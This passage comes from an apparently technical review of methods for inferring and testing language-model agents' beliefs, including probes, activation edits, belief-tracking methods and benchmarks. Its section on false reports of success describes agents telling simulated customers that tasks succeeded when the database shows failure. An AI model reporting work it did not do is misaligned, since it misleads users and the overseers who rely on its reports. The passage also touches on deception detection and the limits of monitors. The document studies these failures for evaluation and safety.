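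They checked the method by comparing the agent's answers with its next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The answer matched the thought in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% of cases where it implied "yes". This shows that two kinds of output from the same model agree, which also makes part of the main result unsurprising. The researchers picked the 100 neglect cases because the agent's written reasoning ignored the observation, so answers that nearly always match the reasoning were likely to be wrong too. The two earlier readings are more informative because the selection did not determine them in the same way.

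The length of the record doesn't explain most of these errors. When Wang and colleagues cut the record to the last two turns, which included the crucial observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia.

An agent can also answer a question correctly and then act against its own answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a text map of a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. The map showed everything, so the model only had to read it. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

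They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a move, and asked it six questions about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. Adding the answers to a forecast of whether the model was about to abandon a good move still improved it somewhat, raising its average precision from 0.273 to 0.334.

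### Reading the belief from activations

An investigator who can read a network's activations can train a probe, a small classifier or regression that maps them to a belief. Training it requires many examples for which the investigator already knows the true state or the ideal belief.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this in a setting where they could calculate the ideal belief exactly. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of the letters A, B and C. A process with three hidden states generated the sequences, and the network never saw the states. After each sequence, Bayes' rule gives an ideal belief over the three states. The researchers looked for a linear map from the activations to this belief:

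b ≈ Wa + c

Linear regression finds the matrix W and the vector c that make Wa + c approximate b, where a is a vector of 64 activations and b is the ideal belief. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and for this process the ideal beliefs form a fractal. The fitted map recovered the same fractal from the activations.

A flexible enough fit can produce spurious patterns, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data still recovered the pattern in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone did not create it.

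A second process had 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol but different later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). A test that compares only the next observation with the agent's forecast can't distinguish beliefs that predict the same next symbol, but a probe can. No single layer contained the whole pattern, which appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. An investigator who probed only one layer might have concluded that the network had no such belief.

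These networks had learned only a toy language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, each of which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions formed a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text and probed it for the current direction. The probe identified the right direction 58% of the time, while an ideal observer who knew the whole procedure would have done so 76% of the time.

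| What the network had been trained on | R² with the ideal belief | Probe names the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text whose direction moved around the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Text whose direction jumped to any of the other seven | 0.41 | 52% |

Jerpelea tested both networks on the ring text. The network in the second row had learned the wrong transition model but scored nearly as well, because a run of recent words is usually enough to identify the direction. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network updates its belief correctly. The shortfall from the ideal observer is also ambiguous, since the network's belief may be inaccurate or the probe may read an accurate belief badly.

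For a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together look like a belief over three or more states. In five of 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Levinson then pushed the activations towards a different state and checked whether the text changed to match. The best candidate scored 0.419, but the random groups' scores, from 0.150 to 0.358, overlapped with those of most candidates. Levinson treats the findings as preliminary.

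### Information that a network holds but does not use

A network's activations may contain everything needed to work out a belief even if the network never works it out. Suppose the delivery robot's network carries its last ten door readings from step to step. A classifier with enough capacity could learn to count them and report a sensible probability that the door is open, but the classifier would be doing the counting. Shai and colleagues' linear map is less able to do such a calculation itself. Even a belief that the network does calculate, though, may have no influence on the action.

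*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information goes unused. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, number of stops and departure time, then saw which flight the user preferred. One version of Gemma-2 9B had learned from a Bayesian reasoner's recommendations, and another from the users' actual choices.

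The researchers used a linear probe to decode each model's belief about the user, then passed that belief to a program that calculated the best recommendation exactly. The table shows how often the program's recommendations matched the Bayesian reasoner's.

| Model trained on | Model's own recommendations | Recommendations calculated from its decoded belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian recommendations | 84% | 86% |
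| Users' actual choices | 69% | 78% |

The model trained on actual choices apparently held information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations. Some of the nine-point difference could come from the probe, which was trained on the Bayesian reasoner's beliefs.

### Inferring the belief from behaviour

An investigator who cannot question an agent or read its activations can still observe its actions and look for the belief under which they make sense. This is difficult because actions depend on goals as well as beliefs.

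Suppose the delivery robot has to choose at once between driving and taking the detour. With its usual rewards of 10 for an open door, −30 for a crash and 3 for the detour, it will drive only if the probability it assigns to the door being open is above 0.825. If a crash is worth 0 to it instead, it will drive at any probability above 0.3. An investigator who sees the robot drive can therefore infer little about its belief without knowing the reward it assigns to a crash.

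The investigator can learn more by varying the rewards. If the investigator keeps raising the reward for the detour, a robot that is 94% confident the door is open will switch to the detour at a reward of 7.6. A robot that is 80% confident but loses only 2 in a crash will switch at the same reward. To tell the two apart, the investigator can double the reward for driving through an open door to 20. The first robot will then switch at 17.0 and the second at 15.6.

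The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over all possible actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they determine both its beliefs and its utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that most current AI systems violate these axioms. They also note that an investigator may be able to assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random, so finding beliefs and goals that fit an agent's actions doesn't show that it has learned anything.

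Inverse reinforcement learning avoids some of the difficulty by assuming that the investigator knows how the environment works and asking only what the agent values. Okcu and colleagues combined it with activation probes. They estimated how much gpt-oss-20b valued each state of the maze from the moves it chose, and decoded its belief about the current state from its activations. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

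R = maxₐ E[g(next state after a)] − E[g(next state after the chosen move)]

where g is the estimated value of a state and the averages E use the decoded belief. This has the same form as decision loss, but with the agent's own belief and values in place of the ideal belief and the true rewards. A gap of zero means that the move was the best one by the agent's own lights. The table compares moves that the model had to make immediately with moves made after reasoning, for states that the probes had not seen in training.

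| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correctly reads whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correctly reads whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe correctly reads the agent's exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Estimated values correctly predict the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Belief-action gap | 0.316 | 0.199 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the decoded belief, even though the belief became harder to decode. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not help simply by giving the model a sharper picture of the maze. However, the estimate of the gap between moves and belief before reasoning is shaky. Guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time, so the estimated values had captured very little of what the model was trying to do. If researchers misjudge the model's goal, it can look as if the model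 is failing to act on its belief.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues recover an agent's model of the environment from its choices, assuming that the investigator can set the agent's goals.

Suppose a door swings shut after every push, and each push opens it with probability 0.8. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then push the door ten times with at most k openings;
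- press the right button, then push the door ten times with more than k openings.

The robot's choice of button shows which outcome it considers more likely. A robot with a correct model presses the right button when k is 7, because the chance of seven or fewer openings is 0.32. When k is 8, it presses the left button, because the chance of eight or fewer is 0.62. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. A robot that wrongly assumed a probability of 0.5 would switch at 5.

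The theorem makes this precise for any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and suppose that it achieves each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.19 if n is 11 and 0.06 if n is 101. The limit is less informative for rare events. If a push opened the door only 1% of the time, the limit with n = 101 would be 0.015, which exceeds that probability, so a competent agent might not have learned that the door can open at all. The theorem also requires an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer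 nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of agents that pursue only goals for the next step.

In this form the theorem is little use for finding wrong beliefs, because the assumption of competence already rules out large errors. When k is 6, the robot that assumes 0.5 would press the left button and succeed 12% of the time, whereas the right button would have succeeded 88% of the time, so its failure rate δ is 0.86. But Richens and colleagues also give a version in which the agent only has to be competent according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, right or wrong, which an investigator can compare with the real environment.

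They tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven competence by giving guarantees for single transitions. It bases each guarantee on goals whose chance of success depends only on that transition.

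Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that may act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that chose by tossing a coin would achieve half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

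The extension to hidden states is surprising because it covers environments where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require hardly any navigation. After the first choice, an agent can succeed by moving at random until it has tried the action often enough, so it only needs to know which outcome is more likely. There is no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the theorem false.

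The result also requires the goals to be stated in terms of the true state, so a robot can achieve its goal without knowing that it has. If the delivery robot's goal were instead to observe "open", and its sensor were stuck on "open", it would succeed whatever it did. It could then be a perfect agent while knowing nothing about doors. Cifuentes does not establish which transitions an investigator could recover from agents whose goals refer to observations.

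Neither theorem gives the agent's belief about the current state. A robot may know exactly how doors respond to a push and still be wrong about whether the one in front of it is open. To find out from its behaviour what it believes about that door, an investigator has to offer it choices whose value depends on whether the door is open, as with the varying detour rewards above.

All these methods also assume the agent is pursuing the goal in question. If a robot avoids the right button for some unrelated reason, it will switch at the wrong value of k, and the investigator will attribute this to a false belief about the door.

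### Testing whether the belief drives the action

A definition of belief that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 builds the link to action in from the start. As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent believes a proposition if it meets two conditions:

- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true;
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

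The paper gives the example of a game in which one player may be weak or strong and the other wants to attack only a weak opponent. If the second player doesn't attack a weak opponent, it believes the opponent is strong, because it would also have held back if it had seen that the opponent was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the opponent was weak. The second condition excludes actions that don't depend on the proposition. For example, a robot that drives at the door whatever it observes has no belief about the door in this sense.

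The definition needs no access to activations and no list of the agent's goals, but it doesn't allow for degrees of belief. Suppose the delivery robot gives a probability of 0.7 to the door being open, and it has to choose at once. It takes the detour, as it would have if it had seen that the door was closed. If it had seen that the door was open, it would have driven through. By the definition, the robot believes the door is closed, even though it gives that a probability of only 0.3. The detour may reflect caution rather than belief, depending on the stakes.

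To apply the definition, researchers change what the agent has observed and check whether it acts differently. Wang and colleagues did this in their 100 neglect cases by adding a description of the true state to the agent's record. The belief scores turned from negative to positive, and the success rates of both kinds of agent rose markedly. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough to finish these tasks, and that failing to update their beliefs had limited their success. Resampling applies the same idea to past runs, and investigators used it on transcripts of Claude agents that had mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

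The result is consistent with the false belief causing the failures, but the added text could have helped in other ways. It also told the agent which facts mattered, and almost any added text might make an agent stop repeating a failing routine. Adding true but irrelevant facts would have tested these explanations. Adding a false description would have been a stronger test, because an agent that acts on its beliefs should then fail in a predictable way.

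Okcu and colleagues edited gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by inserting a sentence stating that the model's second choice of move in a maze was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had originally given its preferred move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it had given it at least 0.95. A neutral sentence, inserted as a control, changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. This shows that the reasoning text influences the action. But because the inserted sentence endorsed a move without describing the maze, the experiment doesn't show that the model acts on its beliefs about the maze.

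Editing activations can target a belief more directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the ideal belief strongly favoured one preference, such as cheap flights. They blended this average into the activations of a model advising a different user. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change when the new belief calls for a different flight and stay the same when it doesn't. The researchers scored both kinds of case and weighted them equally, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

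The model trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 0.77, and the one trained on users' choices scored 0.52. Random edits of the same size barely changed the recommendations. Patching the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second model's score only to 0.61, so the second model had both poorer beliefs and a weaker connection between beliefs and recommendations. The belief could still be decoded from the first model's upper layers, but editing it there had no effect, so a probe trained on those layers would have read the belief at a point where it no longer influenced the answer.

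A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit 33 token positions across eight layers, because changing a single position in a single layer did nothing. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided their model was from its activations, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing the whole 12-token window with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. They stress that the model may still use this information in a way their edits did not reach. Other networks are easier to steer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding vectors learned by probes to the activations of an agent that pushes boxes around a grid could make it choose a longer route for a box.

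### Making the agent write down its belief

Supplying the true state is a useful experiment but no remedy, since a deployed agent has nobody to supply it. Wang and colleagues instead make the agent state its belief in words and revise it at every step. Their method, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), has the agent do three things before it acts:

1. Estimate: write down what it expected its last action to achieve.
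2. Verify: compare this with what it observed.
3. Update: write a new summary of the state of the environment.

This resembles a test of innovations carried out in words. However, a Kalman filter fixes its prediction before the reading arrives, whereas in EVU the agent writes down what it expected after seeing the observation. It could therefore adjust its expectation in hindsight and miss the surprise. Having the agent write its estimate before the environment responds would prevent this.

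Wang and colleagues tested EVU on ALFWorld and two other text-based benchmarks, VirtualHome (household chores) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). The table gives success rates without and with EVU on task types absent from the training data.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
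| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on expert runs | 20.1 → 33.6 | 8.0 → 25.6 | 11.2 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

EVU raised the success rate in all 54 comparisons across models, methods and sets of tasks. Prompting alone raised it by about 3 percentage points on average, and training a small model to use the method raised it by more than 10. Some of the gains from prompting were tiny, such as the rise from 12.8% to 13.6% on VirtualHome, which is one more task out of 125.

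Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the improvement. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reflect several times before acting, it used slightly more reasoning tokens than with EVU (153 against 138) but succeeded on fewer of the ALFWorld tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). A shorter record may explain more of the improvement, because EVU replaces most of the history with the written summary. On ScienceWorld, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 49.7 on familiar types of task and 52.8 on new ones. MEM1, which only summarises the history, scored 67.1 and 64.9, and EVU scored 70.9 and 70.8. The summaries also cut the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893 for Qwen2.5-3B.

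Wang and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no questions on the neglect cases to see which step of EVU corrected the agent's belief. The score started negative, rose with the estimate, became positive with the verification and rose most with the update. But by the last reading the agent had just written down the state of the environment, so it could have answered by copying from its own summary. The success rates are better evidence that the summary affects what the agent does.

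EVU helps someone monitoring the agent because it produces a belief in plain words, which a person or a program can compare with a log of the true state. But it makes mistakes in the summary more serious. If an EVU agent leaves the knife out of its summary, it can no longer see the observation that would have corrected the mistake, and it may have to go back to the table to find the knife again.

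## Measuring wrong beliefs in language-model agents on tasks with a known state

In a simulated household or a test copy of an airline's database, researchers can look up the true state after every action. Finding out what the agent believes is harder, because researchers have to infer the belief from a long text record before they can score it.

### Comparing the agent's implied state with a log

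Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, use the same method in several environments, including ALFWorld and τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing a database of shop orders or flight bookings. A fixed procedure called an extractor reads the interaction so far and works out what state the agent's behaviour implies. A second extractor builds the true state from the simulator's log, the database or the benchmark's answer key. Both describe the state by up to seven components: progress on the task, beliefs about the environment, rule violations, unresolved uncertainty, tool errors, relevant memory, and the next planned step.

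The error at each step is a weighted distance between the two states:

e = √(Σₖ ωₖ dₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance between the two versions of component k, and the weights ωₖ sum to 1. Fidelity is 1 − e.

Suppose the delivery robot's state has three equally weighted components: whether the door is open, whether the robot still has the parcel, and how far it has got with the task. If the robot is completely wrong about the door and right about the rest, e is √(1/3), or 0.58, and its fidelity is 0.42. Fidelity therefore differs from the share of facts the agent has right, which is two thirds here.

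Song and Cai also calculate a "local–global gap", L − F, where F is the fidelity and L is 1 if the agent's latest action was valid and 0 otherwise. For a valid action, the gap equals the error e. On GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by gathering evidence, the gap reached 0.857 at intermediate conclusions. Since L can't exceed 1, the average fidelity there was at most 0.143. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. Song and Cai conclude that agents go on taking valid actions after losing track of the overall task, so a monitor that checks each action separately would miss the problem.

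The accuracy of these numbers depends on the extractors. On GAIA, the true state comes from the benchmark's answer. An agent halfway through a question may have reached a correct partial conclusion that doesn't resemble the final answer, so its fidelity could be low without any false belief. Some of the seven components aren't beliefs. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule has a true belief about the violation, and no fact about the environment makes a planned step true or false. Song and Cai fixed the extractors and weights before analysing the outcomes, so they could not tune them to produce a particular result, but they don't report comparing the extractors' output with human judgements.

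### Runs of errors

An "error avalanche" is a run of consecutive steps on which the error exceeds a threshold, and its size is the sum of those errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the errors 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 contain one three-step avalanche of size 2.1.

The term comes from the theory of self-organised criticality, which physicists developed for systems such as sandpiles. Slowly adding grains to a sandpile sets off slides of all sizes, and the frequency of a slide falls as a power of its size. Song and Cai looked for the same pattern in agents' errors. On the retail tasks, errors clustered more than independent errors would. However, lognormal and truncated power-law distributions fitted the sizes better than a pure power law, and a simple model in which a wrong agent tends to stay wrong explained part of the clustering. On a puzzle, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the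 researchers lengthened the task, but an agent that made one early mistake and never corrected it would show the same growth without any criticality. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

They also describe the spread of errors as "weak chaos" because differences between paired runs of the puzzle grew and then levelled off, as they eventually must in a finite puzzle. The results by dependency depth are more useful. The average difference was 0.12 at a depth of 1, but about 1.9 at every depth from 2 to 8. Errors spread much further once steps depended on earlier results, but longer chains made little difference.

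The results are only modestly useful for predicting failures. When the researchers added stress to the puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. On the retail tasks, however, naturally occurring signs of stress predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well.

In ALFWorld, agents left wrong belief states with probability 0.97 and successful ones with probability 0.82. Song and Cai interpret this as evidence that wrong beliefs there are shallow and recoverable, unlike the belief trap regions that Zou and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues found belief inertia in the same simulator, but they deliberately collected cases in which agents ignored what they saw.

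Agents also left successful states surprisingly often, given that household objects stay where they are until the agent moves them. If the reported figures are probabilities per step, a wrong state lasted 1.03 steps on average and a successful one 1.22. The same averages would also arise if the extractor's successive readings were unrelated and it classed 3% of steps as wrong, 18% as successful and the rest as neither. The result may therefore reflect the extractor more than the agents' beliefs.

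### Outdated memories

For a personal assistant, the hidden state includes the user's circumstances, which can change without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg, but never mentions giving up cycling. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each scenario's two conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about other things.

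Each scenario comes with three queries, for a total of 1,200:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old state, such as a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day;
- a request that mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses. The first figure in each cell is for scenarios where both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The second is for scenarios where a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg.

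| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old state | Request that mentions neither fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |

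Gemini-3.1-pro had the highest overall score, 55.2%, among the models without a memory system. When asked directly, it usually answered that the old fact no longer held, but it often complied with requests that assumed the fact was still true. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have missed most of these failures.

Some of them may be reasonable, though. If a user asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day, the request is evidence that they are riding again. Suppose the assistant gave this a probability of 0.1 before the request, and someone who rides is ten times as likely to make the request as someone who doesn't. The probability should then rise to 0.53. A good assistant would still ask about the leg, but it would not be sure that the premise was false.

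The answer key can also include conclusions that the evidence doesn't establish. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves past statements, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, but its answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. For requests that assumed the old state, it retrieved the newer statement equally often, and the response was wrong 99.0% of the time. When LightMem stored a new statement, the old one was among the top three related memories in 60.5% of cases, but the system classified only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update.

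When new information arrives, the researchers' own system, CUPMEM, uses a language model to mark each related memory as current, outdated, replaced or unknown, and to look for effects on other topics. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two kinds of query. On requests that mentioned neither fact, CUPMEM did worse than Gemini-3.1-pro, so marking a memory as outdated does not ensure that the assistant plans around the change.

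### False reports of success

An agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. The study measured it in 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 ended in the wrong database state. Advani sorted those 1,730 by searching each closing message for phrases reporting success, such as "has been cancelled", or failure, such as "unable".

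| Type of task | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can also check and change the state, which may make false claims less likely. Advani presents this as a hypothesis because only one domain works this way. Models differed just as much. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

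On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. Agents claimed success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, running older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

An agent that falsely reports success may believe it succeeded because it misread a tool's reply, or it may know that it failed. The database doesn't show which, but questioning the agent before it writes its closing message might. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels on 200 sampled runs, but the labels are imprecise because the search phrases don't identify which claim is false. If an agent cancels a booking but forgets the refund, "your booking has been cancelled" is true, yet the run still counts as a false success.

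Advani then tested whether five language models, acting as judges, could recognise false successes from the transcripts. On tau2-bench the best AUROC was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. When they compared false successes with admitted failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the admitted failures as worse. A judge that recognised both as failures would have scored about 0.5.

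For the same reason, the judges' best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is not evidence that they failed. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but the test contained only failed runs, some with a claim of success and some without. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks unseen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier depends heavily on vocabulary. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best AUROC was about 0.69. An engineer who can query the database should check the agent's claim against it directly, and use such a classifier only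 to choose which runs to check first if checking takes a lot of time or money.

### Cleaning the record but not the world

Software that manages an agent's history often shortens it, repairs it after an error or passes it to another agent. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such edits hide a mistake without undoing its effects. They froze agents partway through a task, edited their histories, and let a second model continue from the same point.

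The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. In 319 states where the agent had already entered a wrong value, the experiment measured how often the second model got the next two or three unfinished entries right. These entries usually included the wrong one. The results combine two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5.

| Edit to the record | Entries correct |
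|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A note that names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| The agent's own action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two edits reveal the same correct value, but the false record lowered the score below that of the unedited record. Only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the entry itself, perhaps because the second model treated the entry as finished and never went back to it. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the rest. The two edits also differed in both truth and presentation, since the helpful one was a message from the user and the harmful one appeared as the agent's own action. Testing a false note from the user would help separate these effects.

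In the second experiment, on AppWorld, the researchers paused the agent just after it wrote to the database. They then kept or undid the change and, independently, made the reply to the agent report success or failure. The table shows how often the second model completed the whole task.

| Reply in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
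| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Accurate replies led to better results in both columns. A model that checked the database would have done equally well with either reply, so the models evidently relied on the record. The researchers eventually tested eight models, and the same pattern was clear in six. False reports of failure also did damage. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In a payment system, the same error could cause a duplicate payment. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary error.

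A model that believes a false reply can have a warranted false belief, because the ideal belief is based on the same record. In the 75 original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that reported success had taken effect, so trusting such a report was reasonable. The error comes from the software that edited the record. But even a true reply confirms only that an action took place, not that it was the right one. In the runs that supplied the AgentCE-Bench states, agents declared themselves finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid held a wrong value that the environment had correctly confirmed as entered.

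### Giving agents an explicit belief

One remedy for agents that track the state poorly is to maintain a belief for them. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built an accurate belief by hand for each of three text-based environments and let the agent query it. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent could ask where an egg was and get a list of possible places with their probabilities. After each search, the program removed the places the agent had ruled out. Access to the belief generally helped agents complete more tasks in fewer steps. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two environments where it already completed most tasks, but much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map.

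The researchers also tried removing parts of the belief. An agent with access only to past observations did worse than one that could also ask about places not yet searched. When objects were more likely to be in some places than others, removing the probabilities from the list slowed the agent down but hardly changed its final success rate. This is expected, because a searching agent eventually finds the object even without the probabilities, but finds it sooner with them. With ten possible places and the researchers' distribution, an agent that searches the most likely places first has to search 2.9 places on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

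However, the belief also contained information the agent couldn't have worked out from its observations, because the researchers took the list of possible places from the game's rules. In one case, an egg was in a rubbish bin. Without the belief, Sonnet 4.6 used up its steps searching more plausible places, some of which the game never uses for eggs. Kumar and colleagues could have separated the benefit of tracking uncertainty from that of knowing the rules by giving the memory-only agent the same list at the start.

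In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their own beliefs. One language model lists claims about the environment and rates each on a seven-level scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses the action from the goal, these claims and the latest observation, without seeing the full history. The researchers trained both models together on a text adventure and tested them on that game and two others. The table gives average success rates.

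| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for completing the task | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model kept fixed while the other model learns | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed belief model that writes a plain summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| One model trained to act from the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

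Finer labels helped both models, but most of the benefit seems to come from training the belief model. When the belief model was fixed, labelled claims did 11 to 12 points better than a plain summary. Training the belief model added about 22 more. Without that training, the agents with explicit beliefs did worse than an agent that learned to act from its full history.

The evidence that these beliefs are well calibrated is weaker. Singh and colleagues report that the Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. Always giving a probability of 0.5 would have scored better, at 0.25, although they describe their result as well below that chance level. The score is high largely because they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, although the label was supposed to mean that the agent had no evidence. Between 54% and 68% of the claims with this label were true.

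The fall in the average Brier score from 0.40 to 0.28 also doesn't show that the agent became better at judging uncertain claims. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%, and at least 95% of these were true, so their average score was at most 0.05. The remaining claims must therefore have averaged about 0.5 both times. The training may also have encouraged unnecessary doubt, since one of the four equally weighted parts of the belief model's reward was for using all seven labels evenly, regardless of the evidence.

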